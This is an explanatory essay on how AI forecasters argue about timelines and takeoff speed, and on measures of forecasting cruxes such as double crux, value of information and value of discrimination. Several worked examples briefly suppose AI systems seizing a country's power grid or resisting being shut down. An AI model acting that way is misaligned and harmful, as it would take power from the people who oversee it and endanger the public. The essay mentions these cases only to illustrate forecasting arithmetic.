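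It's much less clear whether the medal is evidence for smooth or sudden progress. Christiano had warned that he was testing a hunch about a field he had never worked in. He expects smooth progress where many people are investing heavily, and few had invested in proving theorems by machine, so a surprise there wouldn't refute that view. Although he described the test as narrow, he said a gold would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

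Luck also mattered. Epoch AI argued that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. In a year with two very hard problems, the same models would probably have missed gold. Their failure on the hardest problem is consistent with Christiano's forecast, which gave AI a 4% chance of solving it.

Whether progress looks gradual or sudden depends on which systems one counts. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written just before the 2025 contest, noted that Google's specialised AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024. Going from four to five in 2025 is the kind of step Christiano would expect, though it came earlier than he thought. But the same article reported that the best general-purpose models could solve only two of six problems on a similar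 American contest in 2025. Within months a general-purpose model solved five at the Olympiad, which looks more like a jump. Yudkowsky had complained in 2021 that people who like smooth graphs can always find some, and in this case each side can find a graph that fits its view.

### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, November 2023

For *AI Timelines*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, brought together three forecasters who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. They were Cotra; Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI; and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. They typed to one another for three hours. Before they started, each gave a median estimate of how many years it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people currently do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

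Kokotajlo and Cotra turned out to use nearly the same model. It estimates how much computing power training such an AI would take and when somebody will have that much, and it counts better algorithms as a reduction in the amount needed. Cotra thought that AI would need larger models and more "schlep", the tedious work of making a clever system useful. The products of 2023 were about as good as she had expected in 2021. Kokotajlo admitted he had been wrong about this, because he had assumed that at least one company would rush down the fastest route. He thought it added only a few years to his forecast.

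Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Cotra was about how capable AI would become while companies could still make models much bigger just by spending more on existing chips. Within a few years, further growth would require new factories. Kokotajlo thought AI would more likely than not be able to do remote jobs before then, while Cotra put the chance at about 25%. She remarked that it is hard to argue about 25% versus 50% because the difference is "literally one bit" of evidence. (It is about 1.6 bits, because the odds triple from 1:3 to 1:1.) A forecaster can pick up that much evidence without being able to say where it came from.

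Cotra and Erdil also thought that Kokotajlo had left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo wanted to add about three years for it, while Erdil preferred to multiply. The choice hardly matters for a four-year forecast, which becomes seven years if you add three and eight if you double, but a 20-year forecast becomes 23 years or 40. Kokotajlo argued that people are too optimistic when they imagine a series of steps, but that this doesn't apply to extrapolating trends, since nobody halves the slope of a solar power graph to allow for delays. He could imagine it happening in 2025, and had already doubled the time until then to get 2027.

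Erdil disagreed with both of them more deeply. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the computing-power model had captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he were sure of this, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If the model missed something important, however, he saw no clear path to AGI. Suppose Cotra's view implies a 90% chance of AGI within 40 years. For Erdil's overall median to be 40 years, he must then give only about a 10% chance within that time if the model is wrong (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). He gave a one in three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175.

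Arguing with Erdil about how much computing power AGI needs would have changed his view very little. When Kokotajlo asked why AGI should take 30 more years after 2030 rather than 3 or 300, Erdil said he was mostly giving the betting odds he would intuitively accept.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

They made more headway when they asked what AI would still be unable to do. Erdil expected strange gaps in its abilities, and mentioned that GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play noughts and crosses. Cotra connected this to transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in a very different setting. People can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah, she said, but AI had nothing like that ability.

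Cotra then described a test in which an AI trained on platform games and puzzle adventures is given a first-person shooter for the first time. She asked whether Erdil would change his mind if it played decently after the equivalent of an hour of messing about. He said he would probably move substantially towards her view.

Habryka assumed that Cotra, given her shorter timeline, expected AI to pass such a test within a few years, and was surprised when she said she was unsure and leaned towards no. She thought AI could speed up AI research without good transfer, because companies would train it on exactly that work. Such an AI would be good at coding the way a grizzly bear is good at catching salmon, by instinct, and hopeless at many other things. Erdil and Cotra agreed about transfer but drew different conclusions about the date, which readers could not have learned from their medians alone.

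At the end, Habryka wrote a summary that all three approved. They had traced much of the gap between their forecasts to transfer. If AI became good at it, Erdil's forecast would move towards Cotra's, and Cotra's towards Kokotajlo's. Transfer wasn't a crux for Kokotajlo, because he expected a fast result either way.

### Six stages to superintelligence

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in six stages and asked what probability each participant would give to AGI by 2027 if events reached each stage. The table gives their conditional forecasts.

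| If this happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Late 2024: the same model, trained to work as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
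| 4. Late 2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and reports say that researchers at AI companies are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all the AI research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's answers rise fairly evenly because she found the whole story plausible and mainly doubted its speed. Erdil's barely move until stage 5, where they jump from 30% to 95%. Cotra asked why, since an AI that automated research might still need a decade to do everything else. He had assumed that AI was running the whole company at that stage. If it only did the research, he said, his answer would be far below 95% and might hardly move from 30%. The largest change in the table depended on how he read one sentence, and a survey would have recorded the 95% without his interpretation.

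Erdil warned at the time that the stages were too vague for anyone to say later whether they had happened, and he was right. In comments on the dialogue in early 2026, Kokotajlo judged that the world was roughly at stage 4. Another commenter pointed out that Erdil's probability should then be 30%. Erdil replied that he couldn't remember how he had interpreted stage 4 when he gave that number, and that he must have had something more impressive in mind. Kokotajlo agreed that one could also argue for stage 3.

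### Cotra's later comments

Around the start of 2025, about a year after the dialogue, Cotra said her timeline had become substantially shorter. In late 2023 and early 2024 she had helped fund tests of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master them in two to three years, but AI was on course to do so in a year to a year and a half.

She had also made a mistake in the other direction. She had expected to have an AI assistant by then that could book flights and restaurants and do simple shopping, and to have it before AI could handle programming tasks of an hour or more. AI could now do the programming, but she still had no such assistant. She told Kokotajlo that her timeline would have matched his if both predictions had gone the optimistic way.

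Cotra then asked how much weight the missing assistant should get as evidence. Someone who thinks useful products always come before powerful ones should treat it as strong evidence against superintelligence by 2027. Kokotajlo gave it almost no weight, and Cotra was in between. He replied that even in 2021 he had expected useful assistants to arrive only a year or two before superintelligence. They were disagreeing about how to interpret something that had already happened or failed to happen, which the original dialogue had barely touched on.

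The written dialogue helped Cotra revise her view because she had recorded a reason for each part of it and could say which parts had failed. Erdil could do the same. He had expected an Olympiad gold in about five years and AI companies with revenue of around $30 billion a year in about ten. A commenter calculated in early 2025 that revenue would reach that level by 2026 if the trend held. Erdil shortened his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30, but he didn't halve it, because AI's progress at acting on its own over long periods was about what he had expected.

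### Kokotajlo and Erdil, November 2026

Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together again on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. By then, Kokotajlo was at the AI Futures Project and Erdil was at Google DeepMind. Patel opened by saying he hoped for a discussion rather than a debate, and he reported that they had agreed on far more than he expected.

When asked why he doubted that extreme superintelligence was near, Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity". This is an intelligence explosion in which the stock of chips stays fixed, as does the supply of data apart from what AI generates. Better AI uses these resources more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI, and the cycle repeats. For an explosion, this must happen many times before the process fizzles out, so that perhaps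 ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil put the chance of this over the next three years at 10–20%, and said that Kokotajlo's figure was over 50%.

Kokotajlo thought AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that he expected progress to accelerate, probably by a lot. He also thought that current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, would "melt away relatively quickly".

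| | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range question | AGI by 2027 | An intelligence explosion within about three years |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | Over 50% |
| Erdil | 6% | 10–20% |
| Erdil's median for automating work | About 2063, for 99% of remote jobs | 2040, for full automation |
| Main difference | Whether AI needs human-like transfer, and whether the computing-power model leaves something out | Whether AI can speed up its own research without more chips and data |

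The short-range gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil has narrowed but is still wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo's odds were about 16 times Erdil's. In 2026 they were at least four times Erdil's if Erdil meant 20%, and at least nine times if he meant 10%. The two men may have converged more than these ratios suggest, because the forecasts cover different events and the 2026 one is probably harder to achieve. Most of the change was in Erdil's forecast. In 2023 his median scenario was that in ten years AI would be a valuable industry but wouldn't have transformed the economy.

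According to Patel, the two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different. They also agreed that civilisation needs a plan under either forecast, which is reasonable, since a 10% chance of an event that size would justify a good deal of preparation. Both thought it a bad idea to antagonise China if a global treaty on superintelligence is likely to be necessary. They could still favour different plans, and Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development.

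Transfer had become less important to the argument than it was in 2023. Kokotajlo expects AI to overcome the problem of transfer as a result of the explosion, so in his view it can't delay the explosion's start. Erdil, asked for predictions for 2027, expected AI that could beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop, and robots that could fold laundry at about human speed. The game prediction comes close to the test that Cotra had described to him three years earlier, but Erdil might mean an AI that trains at length on each game, which would be little evidence of transfer.

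The remaining disagreement was already visible at stage 5 of the old scenario, where Erdil doubted that an AI that automated research would soon be able to do everything else. In 2026 he doubted that automated research would keep speeding itself up for long enough. He and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how AI would treat people once it was more powerful than them, and about how much it matters that today's models mostly seem nice.

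### The same few speakers

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil all agreed to spend an afternoon being questioned by people who knew the subject as well as they did, which few experts do. Cotra was the go-between in 2021, a participant in 2023 and Narayanan's partner in the Asterisk conversation. Kokotajlo took part in the 2023 and 2026 dialogues and the exchanges over *AI 2027*. These few people know one another's arguments well, which helps them quickly find where they differ, but they may also share blind spots.

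The choice of speakers affects who looks like a sceptic. Erdil seems cautious beside Kokotajlo, but his forecast of 2040 for full automation is earlier than the 2050 that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave that spring for AGI, even though full automation sounds like the more demanding milestone. Someone who knew the subject only from the November conversation would think expert opinion ran from 2027 to 2040. Academic economists might have raised objections that neither man would think of.

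Some participants also can't say all they know. In 2023 Kokotajlo told the others that he saw plenty of ways to improve existing algorithms, but hesitated to go into detail because he worked at OpenAI. This was one of his main reasons for expecting AGI soon, and the others had to take it on trust.

### The host's questions

A host's choice of topics determines what the speakers have time to discuss. Habryka began with the disagreement between Cotra and Kokotajlo, which took up more than half of the dialogue, although they disagreed with each other less than with Erdil. Erdil had said at the start that he distrusted arguments for wild conclusions because it's easy to tell a convincing story for or against them. Kokotajlo thought this distrust was a poor guide to the truth. That disagreement may have been the deepest between the two, but they dropped it after a few messages because they didn't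 know how to make progress on it.

Patel had just published an essay arguing for an intelligence explosion. He opened by saying that he and Christiano had already explained why superintelligence might come soon, and asked Erdil to explain why it was unlikely, which put the burden of proof on Erdil. Patel also introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he didn't think this was the most likely outcome, and that people would probably lose control if the companies didn't slow down substantially.

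Kokotajlo could correct a mistake made in front of him, but speakers may not get that chance with a summary written later. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives "around 20%" to superhuman AI before 2029, but in the conversation he said 10–20% over the next three years, which runs to late 2029. If an explosion happens in the summer of 2029, the version people quote will affect how they judge his forecast. Habryka showed his summary to all the speakers before they left, which is an easy way to prevent such errors.

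### Skill in argument and speed of estimates

A persuasive speaker can influence readers even when nobody votes. In a poll after the first transcript of the 2021 conversations came out, 35 readers placed their views on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). The average moved from 5.2 before reading to 6.1 afterwards, and the median from 5 to 7. One reader thought this natural, because Yudkowsky had made lots of arguments while Christiano was mostly trying to establish what each of them believed so that they could bet. If that's right, readers moved away from Christiano's view because he was trying to clarify the disagreement, which is what a dialogue is for. The sample was small and self-selected.

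Holding a dialogue in writing seems to help the less fluent speaker a little. In the 2023 dialogue, participants could answer several points at once and take a few minutes over each. Kokotajlo told Cotra that he would have to ponder one of her long replies, and he could do so without leaving a silence.

Estimates made on the spot are often poor. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano for forecasts about Tesla, Waymo and machine translation in 2024. Christiano answered each within a minute or two, adding "dunno if numbers make sense". In 2023 Kokotajlo said that existing AI could produce hundreds of times more economic value by 2030 with no further progress. When Erdil doubted this, Kokotajlo admitted that he had made the figure up and that a hundredfold was more like the upper limit. Christiano doubled his Olympiad forecast after looking at some past problems. Yudkowsky said he would have to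 look into things before naming a figure above 16%, but he never named one.

Speakers could prepare their numbers beforehand and use the conversation to explain them. Kokotajlo has since run his scenario exercise several times with other people, who found it valuable. They told him that having to write out their own median scenario was more useful than the discussion, so in later sessions he mostly had people write and left out the discussion.

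## Cruxes and how their value is measured

Cotra's idea of giving an AI an unfamiliar game was useful because Erdil said in advance how the result would change his view. A crux is a question, like how the AI would do at that game, whose answer would change someone's forecast on a larger question. Forecasters need cruxes because the larger questions resolve too late to help. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from outside AI. Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to learn whether climate change will have killed or displaced more than two billion people, but they could learn something about it from the global temperature in 2040.

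### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a way for two people to look for a crux together. Suppose Anna thinks that by 2035 some large company will run its accounts department with no human staff, and Ben thinks that none will. They look for a second statement that would make both of them side with Anna if it were true and with Ben if it were false. CFAR calls this a double crux, and the search has five steps:

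1. **Find a disagreement.** Anna and Ben check that they really expect different things.
2. **Make it precise.** They settle what counts as a large company, and whether someone who only signs the books counts as staff. If the disagreement vanishes here, CFAR counts that as a success.
3. **Look for double cruxes.** Each lists the beliefs that their own forecast depends on, and they compare lists. Anna is counting on reliable software and on a law that lets a machine sign the books. Ben accepts the first but doubts the second.
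4. **Check that the crux is real.** Ben imagines reading in 2032 that the law has changed. If he would then find another reason to expect human accountants, the law wasn't his crux.
5. **Repeat.** They ask why they disagree about the law, and carry on until they reach something that they can look up or test.

By the third step, Anna and Ben agree on what the answer depends on, which is progress even if neither can predict what legislators will do. The method relies on people knowing their own beliefs better than their opponents do. In an ordinary argument, Anna might spend ten minutes proving to Ben that the software works when he never doubted it. A third person can help by working out where the other two are talking past each other, as Karnofsky did when he asked Yudkowsky about the Atari result.

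The strict version is hard to satisfy because each person's whole view has to depend on one statement. Most forecasts rest on several reasons, and CFAR concedes that someone may have eight, any five of which would be enough to support their view. A forecaster who gives a probability can instead say how much each answer to a question would change it.

### Three questions and a fourth answer

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, turned this into a measurement. They worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, which had asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The larger question, which they called the ultimate question, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For each possible crux, a participant gave three numbers:

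- her present estimate for the ultimate question;
- the probability that the crux event would happen;
- her estimate for the ultimate question if the event did happen.

The last of these is a conditional forecast. From these three numbers, the researchers calculated a fourth, the forecaster's estimate of the risk if the event did not happen. In one of their examples, a forecaster puts the risk at 25%, gives the event a 20% chance, and would lower her estimate of the risk to 6.2% if it happened. The fourth number is then (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062) / 0.8, or 29.7%.

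Her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, average 25%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The possible changes in a forecaster's estimate, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel out. If she expected her estimate to fall on average, she would already have a reason to lower it. She can still expect to learn a lot from a crux. In this case, there is a small chance of a big fall and a large chance of a small rise.

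This also limits how much someone with a very low estimate can expect to change her mind. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

### Value of information

The value of information is how much the answer to a question is expected to change one person's estimate. The institute measured it with the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who said 25% scores log 0.25 if the event happens and log 0.75 if it doesn't. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Like the Brier score, the log score gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs.

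Suppose the crux event happens and her estimate moves from q, the old one, to p, the new one. She now thinks that reporting p will earn her p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average, and that sticking with q would have earned p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). The difference is her expected gain from the news:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) likewise describes it as the amount by which one person expects her log score to beat another's. Here, the forecaster compares her updated forecast with the one she held before the news.

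She doesn't yet know whether the event will happen, so the formula weights the two possible gains by their probabilities:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × KL(P(U|¬C), P(U))

- VOI is the value of information.
- U is the ultimate question resolving "yes", and P(U) is her present estimate of it, 25% in the example.
- C is the crux event happening, and ¬C is its not happening. P(C) is 20% and P(¬C) is 80%.
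- P(U|C) is her estimate if the event happens, 6.2%.
- P(U|¬C) is her estimate if it doesn't, 29.7%.

With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the institute's published figures, the gain is 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013.

That number means little on its own, so the institute compared it with the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question. This is the maximum possible value, and it equals 0.244 for someone whose forecast is 25%. The crux is worth about 5% of that. McCaslin and colleagues describe this percentage as the share of her uncertainty that the crux is expected to remove.

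The percentage also makes it possible to compare people with very different estimates. In the institute's second example, a sceptic whose estimate is 1% gives an event a 20% chance and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. That crux is worth 0.0023, less than a fifth as much as the first. But she is already nearly sure of the answer, so an oracle would be worth only 0.024 to her, and the crux captures about 9.5% of that value.

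This ranking depends on the score used. With the Brier score, the same calculation gives the first forecaster's crux 4.7% of the maximum and the sceptic's 1.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Using logarithms is reasonable when people disagree about whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in four, but it also gives a lot of weight to small changes near zero, where people find it hard to say what they believe.

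### Red flags

A red flag is an event that would change minds a great deal but is very unlikely. Suppose the forecaster at 25% would jump to 90% if AI systems seized control of a country's power grid, and gives that a 1% chance by 2030. If it doesn't happen, her estimate falls to 24.3%. The value of information is about 0.004, a third of the first crux's, even though the red flag could move her estimate by 65 points and the first crux by only 19.

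In conversation, people often call both kinds of event cruxes, so Rosenberg and colleagues gave red flags a separate name. They also looked for green flags, events that would make people much less worried. A government drawing up emergency plans would want a list of red flags. Two forecasters who hope to learn by 2030 which of them is right would probably see none of these events happen, and would still disagree about as much as before.

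Christiano's Olympiad question was somewhere between the two. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold, which would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. These figures imply that his probability would fall to 28.3% if AI didn't win gold, and that the question's value of information was about 1.3% of the maximum. AI did win gold, so he learned much more than he had expected to.

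### When both sides expect the same thing

A question can be very informative to each of two people without reducing their disagreement. Whether it can be expected to bring their views closer depends mainly on how likely each of them thinks the event is.

Suppose Anna and Ben give the crux the same probability, w. Anna's present estimate is a, and it would become a₁ if the event happened and a₀ if it didn't. Ben's estimates are b, b₁ and b₀. Each person's possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

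a = w × a₁ + (1 − w) × a₀
b = w × b₁ + (1 − w) × b₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

a − b = w × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − w) × (a₀ − b₀)

If Anna's estimate stays above Ben's whatever happens, the right-hand side is the gap they expect to have afterwards, which therefore equals their current gap. If Ben would overtake her in one of the two cases, the term for that case is negative and cancels part of the other. The expected gap is an average of the sizes of the two differences, regardless of sign, so nothing cancels and it is larger than the current gap. The expected gap is therefore never smaller than the current one.

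The institute's two examples show this. The worried forecaster is at 25% and the sceptic at 1%, and each gives her own crux a 20% chance. Suppose both cruxes are the same event. If it happens, the forecasters move to 6.2% and 3.37%, which are 2.83 points apart. If it doesn't, they move to 29.7% and 0.41%, which are 29.29 points apart. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, or 24 points, the same as the gap they started with.

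The expected gap grows when people interpret the same event in opposite ways. Suppose Anna is at 60% and Ben at 40%, and both give the event an even chance. Anna would fall to 30% if it happened and rise to 90% if it didn't, while Ben would rise to 70% or fall to 10%. Their gap would grow from 20 points to 40 if the event happened and to 80 if it didn't.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence follows the same rule because it is jointly convex. So two people can expect an event to narrow their disagreement only if they disagree about how likely the event is. This is a problem for Kapoor and Larsen, who found no strong disagreements about the next few years.

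### Value of discrimination

Now suppose the event is that an AI runs a company's research without people by 2030. Anna puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives the event an 80% chance. Ben puts the risk at 1% and gives the event a 10% chance.

| | Now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's estimate | 25% | 29% | 9% |
| Ben's estimate | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 23.5 | 8.5 |
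| Disagreement by the institute's measure | 0.364 | 0.199 | 0.110 |

The probability-weighted average in each row matches the person's current estimate: 0.8 × 29 + 0.2 × 9 = 25 for Anna, and 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1 for Ben. This time the gap shrinks in both cases. If the event happens, it surprises Ben, whose estimate rises slightly more than Anna's. If it doesn't, that surprises Anna, whose estimate drops 16 points.

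Both estimates rise if the event happens and fall if it doesn't, and the gap narrows because they move by different amounts. Most of the narrowing comes from the case in which the event doesn't happen and Anna becomes less worried.

The value of discrimination is how much the answer to a question is expected to change the gap between two people's estimates. The institute's formula takes their present disagreement and subtracts the disagreement they can expect once the crux resolves:

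VOD = D(a, b) − [w × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × D(a₀, b₀)]

- VOD is the value of discrimination.
- a and b are the two people's present estimates for the ultimate question.
- a₁ and b₁ are their estimates if the crux event happens, and a₀ and b₀ their estimates if it doesn't.
- D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a). The first term is what Ben would gain by adopting Anna's estimate if she were right, and the second is what Anna would gain by adopting Ben's if he were. Nobody knows who is right, so the formula adds them.
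- w is a single probability for the crux event, standing in for both people's.

Anna says 80% and Ben says 10%, so the institute chooses w using the geometric mean of their odds. Anna's odds are 4/1 and Ben's are 1/9. The square root of their product, 4/9, gives odds of 2/3, or a probability of 40%.

With w at 40%, the expected gap is 0.4 × 23.5 + 0.6 × 8.5, or 14.5 points. By the institute's measure, the expected disagreement falls from 0.364 to 0.146, so the value of discrimination is about 0.22, or 60% of the original disagreement. In the institute's study, the best crux removed about 5% of the disagreement for a typical pair.

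Rosenberg and colleagues justify averaging odds by noting that the compromise probabilities of the event happening and not happening add up to 100%. But neither Anna nor Ben believes the compromise of 40%. Anna, using her own 80%, expects a gap of 20.5 points, and Ben expects one of 10. Both figures, and the one from the compromise, are below 24, so here the compromise changes the size of the answer but not its direction.

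When the value of discrimination is positive, the institute calls the question a convergent crux. When it is negative, the question is a divergent crux, and the two people can expect to disagree more afterwards. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will invent a reliable way to control AI. Her estimate of the risk from AI is 25%, and it would fall to 10% if the invention came and rise to 40% if it didn't. Ben gives the invention a 10% chance, and his risk estimate would stay at 1% either way because he never thought control was the problem. The gap between them will therefore be either 9 or 39 points. Using Anna's probability for the invention, the expected gap is 24 points, the same as today. Using the compromise probability of 25%, it is 31.5 points. The expected gap grows because Anna's current risk estimate depends partly on an invention that Ben thinks is unlikely.

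The same numbers can show who ought to bet against each other. In their appendix, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each group expected the other to learn. They combined one side's probability for the crux with how much the other side would change its mind. In the research example, Ben expects to learn about 0.003 from the event. Anna, who thinks it will probably happen, expects him to learn about six times as much. They disagree about how surprised Ben will be, so they could bet on that.

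### Asking for better questions

The measures can also show whether forecasters are working on the right questions. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and catastrophic risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance and would greatly change that person's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI, which excluded most red flags. They then wrote 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters gave conditional forecasts on them.

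They compared 13 of these questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the popular questions weren't chosen to predict extinction, and there were only eight judges, most of them fairly sceptical about AI risk. The results still suggest that popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter.

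The interviewers forgot to ask the experts how likely each event was, and later said they should have. Distinguishing a crux from a red flag requires that probability.

### Do people know what would move them?

These calculations assume that people can say how they would react to events that haven't happened. Molly Hickman, who worked on both of the institute's reports, later wrote in *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* that it is hard to get almost anyone to express beliefs as probabilities. Conditional beliefs are even harder to express this way. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, calls the technique preliminary and notes that CFAR first teaches a separate class on finding one's own cruxes. The LessWrong post *finding cruxes help reality punch you in the face* recommends practising on everyday decisions by asking what would change your mind and then betting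 on it.

Forecasters rarely get this kind of practice on questions about 2100. Participants in the institute's study spent about ten minutes on most cruxes and about an hour on four. Erdil later couldn't remember what he had meant by one of his own conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. Until someone checks, the value of information measures how much people say they would learn.

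A high score doesn't guarantee that a crux explains anything. For example, someone may correctly expect to change her mind if the researchers she most admires change theirs. That crux would score well, but it doesn't show what would persuade the researchers.

### Answers that don't fit together

A forecaster's estimates can contradict each other. Suppose she puts the risk at 1%, gives an event a 10% chance, and says the risk would be 50% if it happened. The event alone would then contribute 5 percentage points of risk, so her implied estimate of the risk without it would be negative. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people who gave inconsistent answers to revise them, but still had to drop six of 647 sets of answers as impossible, and seven more that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100%.

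Two per cent is a low error rate, but the check catches only the worst mistakes. If a sceptic's overall estimate is 0.1% and she gives an event a 5% chance, she can give any estimate up to 2% for the case where the event happens. An answer of 1% implies an estimate of about 0.05% if it doesn't happen, and an answer of 1.9% implies about 0.005%. Both answers pass, but she might not agree with the second implied estimate, which is ten times lower, if someone asked her about it directly.

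The values of cruxes don't simply add up, either. Two cruxes that each remove 5% of a forecaster's uncertainty may together remove much less than 10% if they are signs of the same thing, or much more if each matters only when the other happens. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for estimates that assumed several events at once. McCaslin and colleagues tried it with sets of four questions, but four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations, each of which needs a probability and a conditional forecast.

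### Causes and signs

A conditional forecast combines an event's effects with the evidence the event provides about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of the American government passing strict AI rules. The rules might make AI safer, but a government that has passed them by 2030 may have done so because AI had become alarming. A forecaster could therefore raise her estimate of AI risk if the rules passed and still think them an excellent idea. Most of the study's participants seem to have taken into account all the evidence an event would provide.

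This is the right approach for prediction, where a sign of an outcome is as useful as a cause. It also means two people can picture different events when they read the same words. Asked to suppose that an AI has resisted being shut down, someone who already fears AI may imagine it fighting off a government, while a sceptic may imagine a program that only technically met the definition. They will report different changes to their forecasts, partly because they imagined different events.

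The distinction matters much more to a legislator, who wants to know what the rules would do. She would have to ask forecasters what they expect if the rules pass for a reason unconnected with AI, such as a bargain over an unrelated bill, and compare that with what they expect if the bargain falls through.

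## An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute developed its measures of cruxes for a study in which people who disagreed about AI worked together for eight weeks. The study was an adversarial collaboration, a format scientists first used to settle disputes by experiment.

### An alternative to rebuttals

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term. Scientists who disagree usually publish a finding, a rebuttal and a reply, and then each side goes back to running studies that suit its own theory. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, argue that this habit leaves behind results that nobody can combine, sometimes because opponents use one word for different things and never find out. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe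 the alternative as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. It usually goes like this:

1. Each side describes the other's position fairly enough that the other side accepts the description.
2. Both sides agree in advance which results would move each of them.
3. They design and run the test together, often with a neutral colleague who moderates or does the analysis.
4. They publish the result jointly, including any points on which they still disagree.

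In a typical example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, Bowes (2025) and opponents tested whether people on the right, people at both extremes, or neither are slower to change their beliefs in response to evidence. They ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 people and concluded that the answer depends on the question asked.

Even with data, people don't often switch sides. Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 participants from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said they had changed their beliefs, a quarter said they hadn't, and the rest said it was complicated. One remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All 29 came from projects that were published or close to publication, so the survey probably makes the format look better than it is.

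No experiment can show whether AI will destroy civilisation by 2100, so the institute kept only the first two steps of an adversarial collaboration. It replaced the experiment with forecast questions, most of which resolve by 2030. The participants agreed on what to look for but have had to wait for the results.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The study followed a persuasion tournament that the institute held in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion there did not materially change the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not really understood the case for AI risk, while others suspected that the specialists had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics.

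In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. They chose 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who in the tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, they sought 11 people likely to put the risk above 10%, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group.

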